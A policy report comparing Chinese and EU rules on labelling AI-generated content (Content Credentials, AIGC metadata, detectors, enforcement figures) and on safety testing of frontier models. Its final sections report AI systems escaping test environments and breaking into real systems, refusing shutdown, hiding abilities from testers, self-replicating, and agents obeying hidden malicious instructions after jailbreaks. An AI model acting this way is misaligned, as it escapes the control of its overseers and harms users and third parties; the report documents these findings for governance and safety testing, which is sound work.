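The Code does not name a format for signed metadata, but IPTC interprets its description as fitting only Content Credentials, a technology from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). TC260's security guide also provides for signatures, so China has a possible alternative. But the Code requires time-stamps and openly readable markers that follow established standards. It would be hard for a Chinese marker to meet these requirements if outsiders cannot check its security data.

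Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) released in January, works as follows for a newly generated video:

1. The generator writes a statement that AI created the video, with the time and the name of the software.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, leaving out the space for the record itself.
3. It puts the statement and the hash into one record and signs the record with its secret key.
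4. It attaches a certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority confirms whose key this is. If possible, it also obtains a time-stamp from an independent service.
5. A viewer's software later checks the signature and calculates the file's hash again. If the new hash differs from the one in the record, somebody has changed the file.

A record is "valid" if nobody has altered it since signing and the certificate was in date and has not been revoked. It is "trusted" if the viewer's software also accepts the authority behind the certificate. In both cases, the check covers only whether the provenance information is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether the content is true (C2PA, 2025).

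### One file with both markers

The Hangzhou provider can combine the systems if it applies them in the right order. It first makes the video with its visible label and watermark. It then writes the AIGC line into the metadata, with a Chinese signature in ReservedCode1 if it wants one. Finally, it adds the Content Credential, whose hash also covers the AIGC line.

The order matters because each marker can contain a hash of the file. If the Chinese hash covered the Content Credential and the Content Credential's hash covered the AIGC line, each would have to exist before the other. The provider avoids this by calculating the Chinese hash from the picture and sound only. TC260's security guide lets providers choose which content to hash and gives recommendations for JPEG, PNG and other formats.

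Nothing in the two formats prevents one file from carrying both markers. China's rule of one marker per file applies to AIGC lines, and a Content Credential is a separate structure. To be safe, the provider should not copy the whole AIGC line into the Content Credential, because the copy might count as a second marker.

C2PA allows only a short list of algorithms for hashes and signatures. The list excludes SM3 and SM2, the national hash and signature algorithms that China promotes. A Chinese provider could use SM2 in the reserved code and an algorithm from C2PA's list in the Content Credential. Creating two signatures takes little computing time, but the company would have to manage two sets of keys.

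A video from Hamburg is harder for a platform in Hangzhou to identify as AI-generated. It may have a valid Content Credential and watermark but no AIGC line. The Measures define a hidden marker broadly enough to include a Content Credential, but the compulsory standard recognises only the AIGC format in metadata. A platform that looks only for that format would find nothing and have to rely on the uploader's declaration or visible traces. European providers could add the AIGC line with a little code, and Chinese platforms could start reading Content Credentials, without any change to either side's law.

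### What happens when the platform adds its number

When the Chinese platform replaces HV-0417 with PB-88301 in the last part of the AIGC line, it changes the file. The generator's signature remains intact because it covers the record, which is unchanged, but the hash in the record no longer matches the file. Software in Hamburg would therefore warn that the video has changed since signing, just as it would if a forger had altered the minister's words.

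The provider could prevent this by leaving the AIGC line out of the hash. C2PA allows exclusions but recommends hashing such metadata where possible. If the line were excluded, a forger could replace the producer's name and the Content Credential would still pass validation. Only a Chinese signature in the reserved code could then reveal the forgery. The provider would probably also have to reserve space in the file, because a longer platform number could otherwise shift the data after it and invalidate the hash anyway.

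The platform would do better to add its own signed record. It would first check the generator's record, then write its number, calculate a new hash and sign a new record that names the earlier version as its "parent". The old record would stay in the file, so a viewer could see that HZVIDEO generated the video and that PLATFORM-B later changed the metadata and published it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) recommends the same parent link for later AI edits and allows custom fields, such as a number for the content.

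C2PA also has a simpler "update" record for cases where the record changes but the content does not, according to its implementation guidance. It would not work here because it cannot contain a new hash and the old one already fails to match, so the platform needs a full record.

Viewers relying on that record have to trust that the platform checked the original file, since they can no longer compare it with the generator's hash once the platform has overwritten it. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because large platforms in both Europe and China normally convert uploads into several sizes and formats, which also breaks the match.

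The Labelling Measures do not require a platform to repair a Content Credential, and the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. For now, the agency can avoid the problem by sending its original file to Europe rather than a copy downloaded from the Chinese platform.

A newer technique may help. *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level* (Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sign the compressed video data directly. The technique comes from the Joint Video Experts Team, which develops international video formats. The signature should survive if a platform edits only the surrounding metadata, but converting the video would still break it.

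### Who can trace the video

The number in ProduceID means nothing to an ordinary viewer. In 2025 IPTC noted that no globally recognised system exists for numbering individual pieces of content. Each Chinese provider assigns its own numbers, and only that provider's records can connect HV-0417 with a user.

Chinese law requires providers of such services to verify their users' identities. If the provider stores the number with the account, the police can trace the file to the provider and then to a person. They can use the platform's number in the same way to find the account that uploaded the video. Article 12, under which companies share labelling information to combat crime, does not mention a court order.

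The EU Code does not call for a content number. It encourages but does not require providers to record their own name, the AI system and the time, and it instructs them to leave out privacy-sensitive information. Providers that choose to log output must let users control what is logged and for how long, and must respect the protection of journalists' sources. The Code's detectors must delete a submitted video immediately after checking it, although the provider may keep minimal traffic data for a limited time for security.

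| Who wants to know | Chinese marker | Marker under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer with free software | The provider, the latest platform and their numbers, but no user | That AI made or changed the video, and which company signed the record |
| The provider | The user, if it stored the number with the account | The user, only if it kept a record that EU privacy law allows |
| The police | The user, through the provider's or platform's records | Whatever the provider has kept, through criminal procedure |

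The files differ less than the rules suggest. A Content Credential's certificate names the signer, so a European viewer usually learns which company marked the video, even though the Code does not require the company's name as a separate entry. C2PA also requires an identifier for each version of a file. A European provider could store that identifier with a user's account and trace the video just as a Chinese provider can. China and the EU disagree about whether companies should build such a database and who may search it.

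As with the logs for unlabelled copies, such a database could lead the police to a satirist as easily as to a fraudster. It would do little to catch a careful criminal, who can delete the metadata or run an open-source generator at home. Tracing through metadata works best against people who do not know the marker is there, many of whom will be ordinary users.

Content Credentials can also compromise privacy, because they can include a creator's identity, location and editing history. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that states could misuse the system and that it could contribute to the suppression of speech. Users can remove only some kinds of information. If China and the EU agreed to use Content Credentials, they would still need to decide which information a provider may include.

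### Whose certificates count

A signature helps a viewer only if the viewer's software can identify trusted signers. In C2PA's system, certificate authorities issue certificates to companies, and trust lists name the authorities that software should accept. In June 2025, C2PA opened a programme to assess authorities. If a company misuses its key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Records without an independent time-stamp then become invalid, including old ones. This is one reason the Code's requirement to add the time is useful.

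This gives considerable power to whoever runs the lists and the authorities. If Chinese platforms relied on C2PA's list, a coalition in which American companies have a large role could decide whether software treats a Chinese broadcaster's videos as trusted, and Beijing would reasonably worry about sanctions. If European software instead accepted every authority that the Chinese government approved, an authority under political pressure could certify a false signer, or revoke the certificate of a news organisation that had annoyed the government. The organisation's new videos would then fail the check when people most wanted to know whether they were real.

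The two sides could keep separate lists. C2PA expects different software to use different lists, and its distinction between "valid" and "trusted" makes this workable. European software could report that the minister's video is unchanged since HZVIDEO signed it and that the certificate comes from an authority on a Chinese list. Viewers would get correct information about the file without the EU vouching for the authority. The EU already publishes lists of approved providers of electronic signatures, so it has experience running such a system.

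Mutual recognition of certificates would also require each side to inspect the other's certificate authorities, learn quickly about stolen keys and be able to challenge a revocation. They could begin by exchanging warnings about stolen keys, since both want to stop criminals from signing fakes in a real company's name.

### Where engineers from both sides already meet

C2PA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, both take part in the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, which started in 2024. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, convenes it with ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations.

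Its 2025 survey, available in English and Japanese as the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, describes 34 specifications for provenance, watermarks, identifiers and related subjects. The collaboration can point out gaps and suggest new work, but it does not issue binding standards. The survey expressly does not represent the official position of any national member body.

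ISO is working on its own standard for Content Credentials, ISO 22144, which the survey listed as "in progress" in 2025. In its July 2026 paper on synthetic content, C2PA already called its specification an "international standard", but it cited its own version 2.4, not an ISO text. An ISO standard matters to China because national standards bodies take part in ISO, whereas companies and other organisations run C2PA. An ISO standard could still leave open which certificates each country trusts.

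TikTok provides a more practical connection. C2PA (2026) announced on 27 July that the company had moved from general membership to the steering committee, where it helps direct the technical work. TikTok has labelled more than three billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks, creator tools and other methods. That total does not show how many labels came from Content Credentials or how many were correct.

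ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also runs Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, which must follow the AIGC rules. ByteDance's engineers therefore have reason to understand both formats. But a company's seat does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and European officials who distrust TikTok may see its role as a reason for caution.

These forums could first produce a public table that translates between the formats. A Chinese "1" corresponds roughly to C2PA's category for content created entirely by AI. C2PA has other categories for a photograph improved with AI and for a composite with one AI-generated part, but the Chinese Label does not distinguish these cases. C2PA's categories for AI content also have no equivalent of the Chinese "may be" or "suspected". If software translated a "3" into a statement that AI made the video, it would present one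 platform's guess as fact.

China and the EU could also agree on a common test for watermarks. The Code notes that recognised methods and benchmarks do not yet exist, so European providers test their systems by their own methods. Laboratories on both sides could compress, crop and re-record the same set of videos and count how many watermarks survive. They would not need to exchange secret keys or user records.

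## What happened when labelling became compulsory

By December 2026, China's labelling rules had applied for fifteen months and the EU's for four. Companies in China have labelled enormous quantities of AI content, but unlabelled videos are still easy to find. The first European data show a similar gap in labelling.

### China: billions of labels, and many videos without one

In the first four months of compulsory labelling, large AI services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion pieces of text, images, audio and video, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). Leading social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million items. The platforms' total is much smaller, presumably because most chatbot answers are never posted there.

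Xinhua also cites a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The team said hidden markers helped cut the time needed to trace those responsible for AI-generated fake news from an average of 72 hours to 12 in one cross-border investigation. It also found that users had become nearly 40% more sceptical of unfamiliar content. People may therefore fall for fewer fakes, but they may also trust genuine videos less.

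*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study of the first ten months by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives a less favourable account. Qian compared the rules with official enforcement notices, companies' products and policies, users' complaints and her own searches. In early June 2026, during a national campaign against AI misuse, she still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote (Xiaohongshu), two of China's largest social platforms. The newsletter ChinaTalk had reported the same in February in *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*. Neither search used a random sample, so the share of AI videos without labels is unknown.

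Some videos arrive without a marker that the platform can read. Xinhua's reporters found tools for removing markers on sale for as little as 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), and clips from American generators such as Sora and Veo are made without China's marker. For these videos, the platform must rely on a detector, software trained to distinguish AI content from human work. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had changed part of a genuine image.

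Platforms also have commercial reasons to be lenient. ChinaTalk argues that none of them wants to be stricter than its competitors, and that the government itself promotes AI video as a source of economic growth. Rednote has more reason to act because it markets itself as a place for human contact. From January to April 2026, it dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI.

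The CAC has responded with repeated campaigns. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reported the February results in the table below, and MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reported the March results. The later totals come from *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

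| Announced in 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content that misled the public | 13,421 accounts penalised; more than 543,000 items removed |
| March | Short videos without required labels, including staged scenes made without AI | More than 37,000 videos removed; labels added to more than 600,000 |
| April onwards, first phase | AI misuse in general | More than 6 million items removed; action against 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products |
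| September, second phase | False information, violence, impersonation and harm to minors | More than 5.61 million items removed; action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps |

These totals are poor evidence of whether labelling works. The two largest cover many offences besides missing labels, and removals can rise because the authorities search harder or because more people break the rules. The totals are also small compared with the amount of new content. OCPL puts video uploads in China at more than 130 million a day, so 5.61 million items equal about 4% of one day's uploads. OCPL makes a similar comparison with a campaign that removed 960,000 items, but The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) shows that this campaign took place between April and June 2025, before the labelling duties applied.

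The CAC punishes companies as well as users. In April 2026 it found that three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng, had not labelled content properly, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). It summoned the companies, ordered corrections and issued warnings. It also penalised the people responsible, but did not say how.

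### Paying to avoid the label

The Chinese rules let users request copies without the visible label, and ByteDance's services handle these requests differently. Its short-video service Dramart explains the legal requirements to users who choose this option. Jimeng, called Dreamina abroad, offers it only to paying subscribers.

The Measures do not regulate the price of videos without a visible label, and these videos must still carry the hidden marker. But selling them gives a provider a reason to make them attractive, and a fraudster can easily afford a subscription.

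OCPL also found that ByteDance's overseas service for its video model Seedance 2.0 left out the visible mark by default. People in China could reach the service through a VPN and post the videos on Chinese platforms.

Marking varied between versions of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. The Next Web (2026) reported that ByteDance promised visible marks and Content Credentials for the model's overseas launch in the video editor CapCut in March. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* also describes a hidden watermark. But for developers who build the model into their own apps, the watermark is off by default, according to the technical documentation in Cloudflare's *seedance 2.0 fast*. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* lists all three markings for newer models, including an image generator available to subscribers in Europe.

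ByteDance can therefore mark its output when it chooses to. Whether a video is marked depends on which product the user made it with, and a platform that receives the video cannot tell which product that was.

### Human work flagged as AI

In 2025 Rednote flagged a commissioned drawing by an illustrator known as "Angel from Mercury" as possibly containing AI. On 29 October the illustrator drew a complete picture in a livestream to prove that the work was human, but the accuser, another illustrator, remained unconvinced. Qian describes the case in *Prove You're Human* and writes that such demonstrations have become normal among Chinese illustrators.

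Writers have similar problems. Many Rednote and Weibo users complain that the platforms flagged texts as AI-generated when they had written them themselves using popular templates. The OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes Chinese students who faced academic penalties because software wrongly identified their papers as AI-generated. University checks are separate from the Labelling Measures, but they use the same kind of software.

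OCPL argues that mistaken AI flags and evasion reinforce each other. People whose genuine work is flagged as AI-generated learn how to avoid detection, and their methods also work for content that is AI-generated.

### Europe: most risky deepfakes had no label

Before marking and labelling were compulsory in the EU, most widely used image generators did not do either adequately. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 of them and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate deepfake labels in 8%.

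In *Drowning in AI Slop*, a later audit of what platforms do with AI content, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for fifteen terms on subjects where deception could do serious harm, such as "war" and "flood", and five about AI itself. Three researchers then checked 500 of the posts by hand against the European Commission's definition of a deepfake.

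The study found 75 deepfakes. Of the 43 found through searches on risky subjects, only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Among the deepfakes with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

With only 43 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, even if the sample had been random. The researchers also counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

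On 21 September they ran a second test, this time with content they knew was AI-generated. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) |

Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable signal, so the platforms could have recognised most of them without guessing. They labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from Kling, a generator by the Chinese company Kuaishou. The Gemini files had Content Credentials, while the Kling files had AI information in their metadata but no Content Credential the researchers could verify. A common format would not prevent every labelling failure, however, because TikTok and YouTube also missed the OpenAI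 files, which had Content Credentials.

When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone. Only TikTok consistently added new ones to the files it had labelled. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and reposts it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file with no marker.

The audit does not show that anyone broke the law, because the AI Act's labelling duties do not apply to private individuals or to these platforms when they distribute content, and the December deadline for older generators had not yet passed.

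Some providers were still explaining their plans after the rules took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. On the day of the December deadline, iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) and Jarovsky covered the new duties, but it was too early for results. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating the September uploads with the same ten tools.

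### No required accuracy

China sets a minimum size for visible labels but does not specify how many unmarked AI videos a platform must catch or how many human posts it may wrongly flag. TC260's guidance on detection is non-binding, and OCPL calls it vague. The EU's Code of Practice discusses error rates and false positives (human work that a detector flags as AI) but sets no numerical limits. Inspectors on either side can identify a missing label, but they have no agreed figure for judging a detector that fails to catch unlabelled AI content.

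Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Gets Flagged?* that neither the EU nor China requires companies to test detection across languages, cultures or groups of people. They reviewed seven watermark benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison). Only one, for audio, reported results by language and group. In that benchmark, which covered 25 languages, women's speech produced more false positives than men's after certain changes to a recording.

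Text watermarks can be unfair too. Nemecek and colleagues describe research on essays whose writers had used AI only for permitted language corrections. Essays by non-native English speakers had stronger watermark signals because the AI had changed more of their words, so a detector was more likely to treat them as AI-written. Translation can cause the opposite error by removing so much of a text watermark that detection becomes little better than chance. The effect of audio watermarks on Mandarin speech is unknown. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, and audio watermarks alter sound frequencies, but the usual tests do not examine how the two interact.

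### What a 1% error rate means

Even a small error rate affects many people on a large platform. OCPL reports that Rednote receives more than nine million posts a day. Suppose a platform checks nine million posts with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts and catches 80% of AI posts. The number of human posts it wrongly flags and the number of AI posts it misses both depend on how many of the posts are AI-generated.

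| | If 10% of posts are AI | If 1% of posts are AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts caught | 720,000 | 72,000 |
| AI posts missed | 180,000 | 18,000 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 81,000 | 89,100 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 10% | 55% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but most of its flags are wrong in the second. That case becomes more likely as labelling improves, because once hidden markers and users' declarations identify most AI posts, the detector has to find the few that remain among millions of human ones.

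Human reviewers could correct the mistakes, but the platform would need many of them. If each of the 81,000 wrong flags took one minute to review, those flags alone would require about 170 people working eight hours a day, and the correct flags would require more. The platform could instead set the detector to flag fewer posts, but it would then miss more AI posts.

### Testing detectors on the same files

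As with watermarks, the EU and China could test detectors on the same files. This is the most useful practical step that follows from the evidence, because their current figures are not comparable. Chinese authorities mostly report how many removals they make, while the European audit measures how many known deepfakes had a label.

Laboratories on both sides could assemble genuine and AI-generated files, including genuine images that AI has partly changed. The AI-generated material would come from both Chinese and Western generators, and the files would cover Mandarin and several European languages. Volunteers could supply the faces and voices, so the laboratories wouldn't need to collect personal data from social media. The laboratories would then compress the files as WeChat or Instagram does and run each detector on them.

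The EU and China should report missed AI content and false positives separately for each language and group, as Nemecek and colleagues recommend. An overall accuracy of 95% could hide a detector that works well in English and badly in Polish. Each side could keep some test files secret so that companies cannot train their detectors on them. Both would have to add new files regularly, because detectors can lose accuracy on images from unfamiliar models. OCPL cites research in which the loss was up to 40 percentage points.

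With only a common test method, China could still accept more false positives to catch more fakes, and the EU could choose to miss more fakes in order to have fewer false positives. Both would know the error rates that their choice produces, and an illustrator disputing a finding that their work was AI-generated could cite the detector's error rate.

### Could better detectors help censors?

The main objection to cooperation is that China's regulator of AI labels also removes political and social criticism. Jiang (2026) reports in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* that in February 2026 the regulator announced a single campaign against AI misuse, misinformation and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments". In June the authorities announced action against accounts that had made AI spoofs of the defence ministry's spokesman and other military figures,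 according to 香港中通社's *中國處置一批利用AI製作生成涉軍虛假信息賬號* (2026). Under European rules, the makers of such satire would generally have to label it but not remove it. European laboratories that helped improve detectors might also enable Chinese platforms to find both these videos and critics who use AI to disguise their faces or voices.

Supporters can reply that China does not need an AI detector to find political speech. Platforms can search for a spokesman's face or a forbidden phrase whether or not AI produced the content. ChinaTalk found plenty of unlabelled AI videos on Chinese platforms but very little political dissent, which suggests that the censors already have effective tools. More accurate detectors would also protect some genuine speech, because fewer real videos, such as footage of police violence, would carry a "suspected" notice.

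This reply is convincing for most content but not for the disguised critics, whose use of AI may be the only thing a platform can detect. The joint test should therefore measure only whether AI made or changed a file, and it should use no real political posts. Participants should exchange scores rather than detector software or users' data. A company could still use the scores to improve its detector, so some risk would remain. But with those limits, the test would give Chinese censors little they don't already have, and it would give people on both sides their first comparable figures on how often platforms mistake human work for AI.

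## Safety tests for the most capable models

Laboratories can compare AI detectors using only a collection of texts, pictures and videos. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus is more delicate, because the best test questions and a capable model's answers are also dangerous. The EU and China both want developers to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for many of the same dangers. EU law requires these tests, while China relies mainly on guidance and voluntary promises.

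### Which models the European duties cover

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or ten million billion billion. Engineers often estimate this total as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold:

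6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The threshold is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Many recent models, including several leading Chinese ones, use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used 40 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold, and it might be almost as capable. The Commission can therefore also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

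Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is separate from the code on AI-generated content. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter (the "Safety chapter" below). Like the other code, this one is voluntary, as the chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the Act's underlying duties are mandatory.

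### From a possible danger to a release decision

Suppose a provider has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. If it follows the Safety chapter, it works through these steps:

1. *Identify the risks.* The provider looks for systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. It must always include four, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
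2. *Evaluate the model.* The provider tests how much the model could help someone produce a pathogen, works out how an attack might unfold, and estimates how likely and how serious it would be. The testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would, for example by giving the model tools or getting around its refusals. Independent outsiders must normally test it too, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.
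3. *Set acceptance levels.* The provider defines measurable levels of risk and decides which it will accept. One level might be that the model helps beginners complete a laboratory step that they could not complete with a search engine. The provider must leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities.
4. *Reduce the risk.* The provider can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor its use or limit who has access. If the risk is still unacceptable, the provider must not release the model.
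5. *Report.* The provider sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. After release, it must report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

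The provider, not the Commission, chooses the acceptance levels. The wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" but sets no figures, so two companies can follow the Code and accept different amounts of biological risk. This flexibility makes sense while the science of testing is young, but it leaves Europe without a common risk threshold that a Chinese authority could recognise.

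### What the AI Office can do if it doubts a company's tests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Gao Ya (2026), in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, notes that the AI Office can now demand documents, require access to a model, order corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the market.

The AI Office does not approve models before release, but it can evaluate one itself if the company's documents leave compliance unclear or if there are signs of a systemic risk. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

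An incident in July 2026 showed how much the Office depends on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

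### China's guidance, frameworks and promises

China's compulsory security assessment for public AI services focuses mainly on content, including political content. Several other texts address catastrophic failures, but none is binding.

The most official document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is voluntary guidance, but TC260 also writes compulsory standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the previous version as evidence of how the party-state studies a new technology before settling on a policy.

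TC260 divides AI risks into faults of the technology itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control. It grades these risks by where people use the AI, how advanced it is and how widely it is used, not by training computation. The framework describes models that refused to shut down, models that hid their abilities from testers, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The last closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. TC260 also calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

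However, European officials could not adopt the framework as it stands. It counts producing illegal information as a model failure, and in China illegal information includes forbidden political speech. It also lists other countries' export controls among the risks to the AI supply chain.

In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that China's approach to testing combines self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in the same article that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards.

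The closest Chinese counterpart to the European Safety chapter is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025 and released a second version in July 2026. Under the framework, a developer first identifies risks and sets thresholds, then analyses and evaluates the model, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them.

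In the framework, a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger protection, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives one of the first version's red lines for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer should not release a model that crosses a red line, and may have to stop working on it. The framework is voluntary, so nobody can punish a developer who ignores it.

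In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. Under a later version, signatories should strengthen their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". These commitments are much less specific than the European Safety chapter. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' published safety policies with that chapter in November 2025, it listed policies for five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, has since offered a sample policy in Chinese and English, modelled on a draft of the European Code.

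The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions that includes Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Its founders presented it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Foreign institutes can talk to the association, but it has no power over companies and leaves the testing to its members.

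### Three dangers that both sides recognise

| Danger | European Safety chapter | TC260 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Always assessed, together with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | The 2025 version covers knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Has a red line; suggested tests include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench |
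| Cyberattacks | Always assessed | Covers easier attacks, outdated defences and attacks that AI starts by itself | Has a red line |
| Loss of control | Always assessed: can people still direct, change or shut down the model? | Covers models that refuse to shut down, deceive testers or escape from tests | Has a red line; the laboratory also tests for deception and self-replication |
| Is it binding? | No, but the duties in the AI Act are | No | No |

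The definitions of biological risk are especially close. Both the Safety chapter and the Chinese red line concern whether a model makes it significantly easier for people to obtain or use biological weapons. Both sides can also use the same public tests from American organisations, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks. Neither test can prove that a model would help someone in a real laboratory, but European and Chinese testers who gave a model the same questions could compare their results directly.

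Harmful manipulation is also on both the European and Shanghai lists, but like misinformation it is a poor subject for a joint test, because the two governments would disagree about what is harmful. The European list is also broader. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights, which none of the Shanghai red lines covers.

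### What tests of Chinese models have found

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework to Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models also crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

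These results are already old. In September 2026 TC260 described advanced models that had completed multi-step simulated cyberattacks on their own, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that no model had reached even the warning level for cyber offence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the laboratory's tests in February with harder cyber scenarios. The new round covered five areas but left out biological and chemical risks, where the first round had been least certain.

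A different test can give a more worrying result. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems software tools and told each to make a working copy of itself on the same computer. Eleven succeeded, including some that used Alibaba's Qwen models. The test measured the systems' ability to copy themselves when told to. It did not show that a model would do so against its users' wishes, or that it could survive on a computer whose owner wanted to delete it.

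The most detailed government evaluation of a Chinese developer comes from the United States. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models, which it ran on its own servers, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents that used the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those using the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

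DeepSeek gave a milder account in its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in the same month. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better when DeepSeek's external filter checked the conversations. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek included the protection it can add to its own service, whereas CAISI tested what someone gets by downloading the model and attacking it. CAISI's test is the relevant one for criminal use, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

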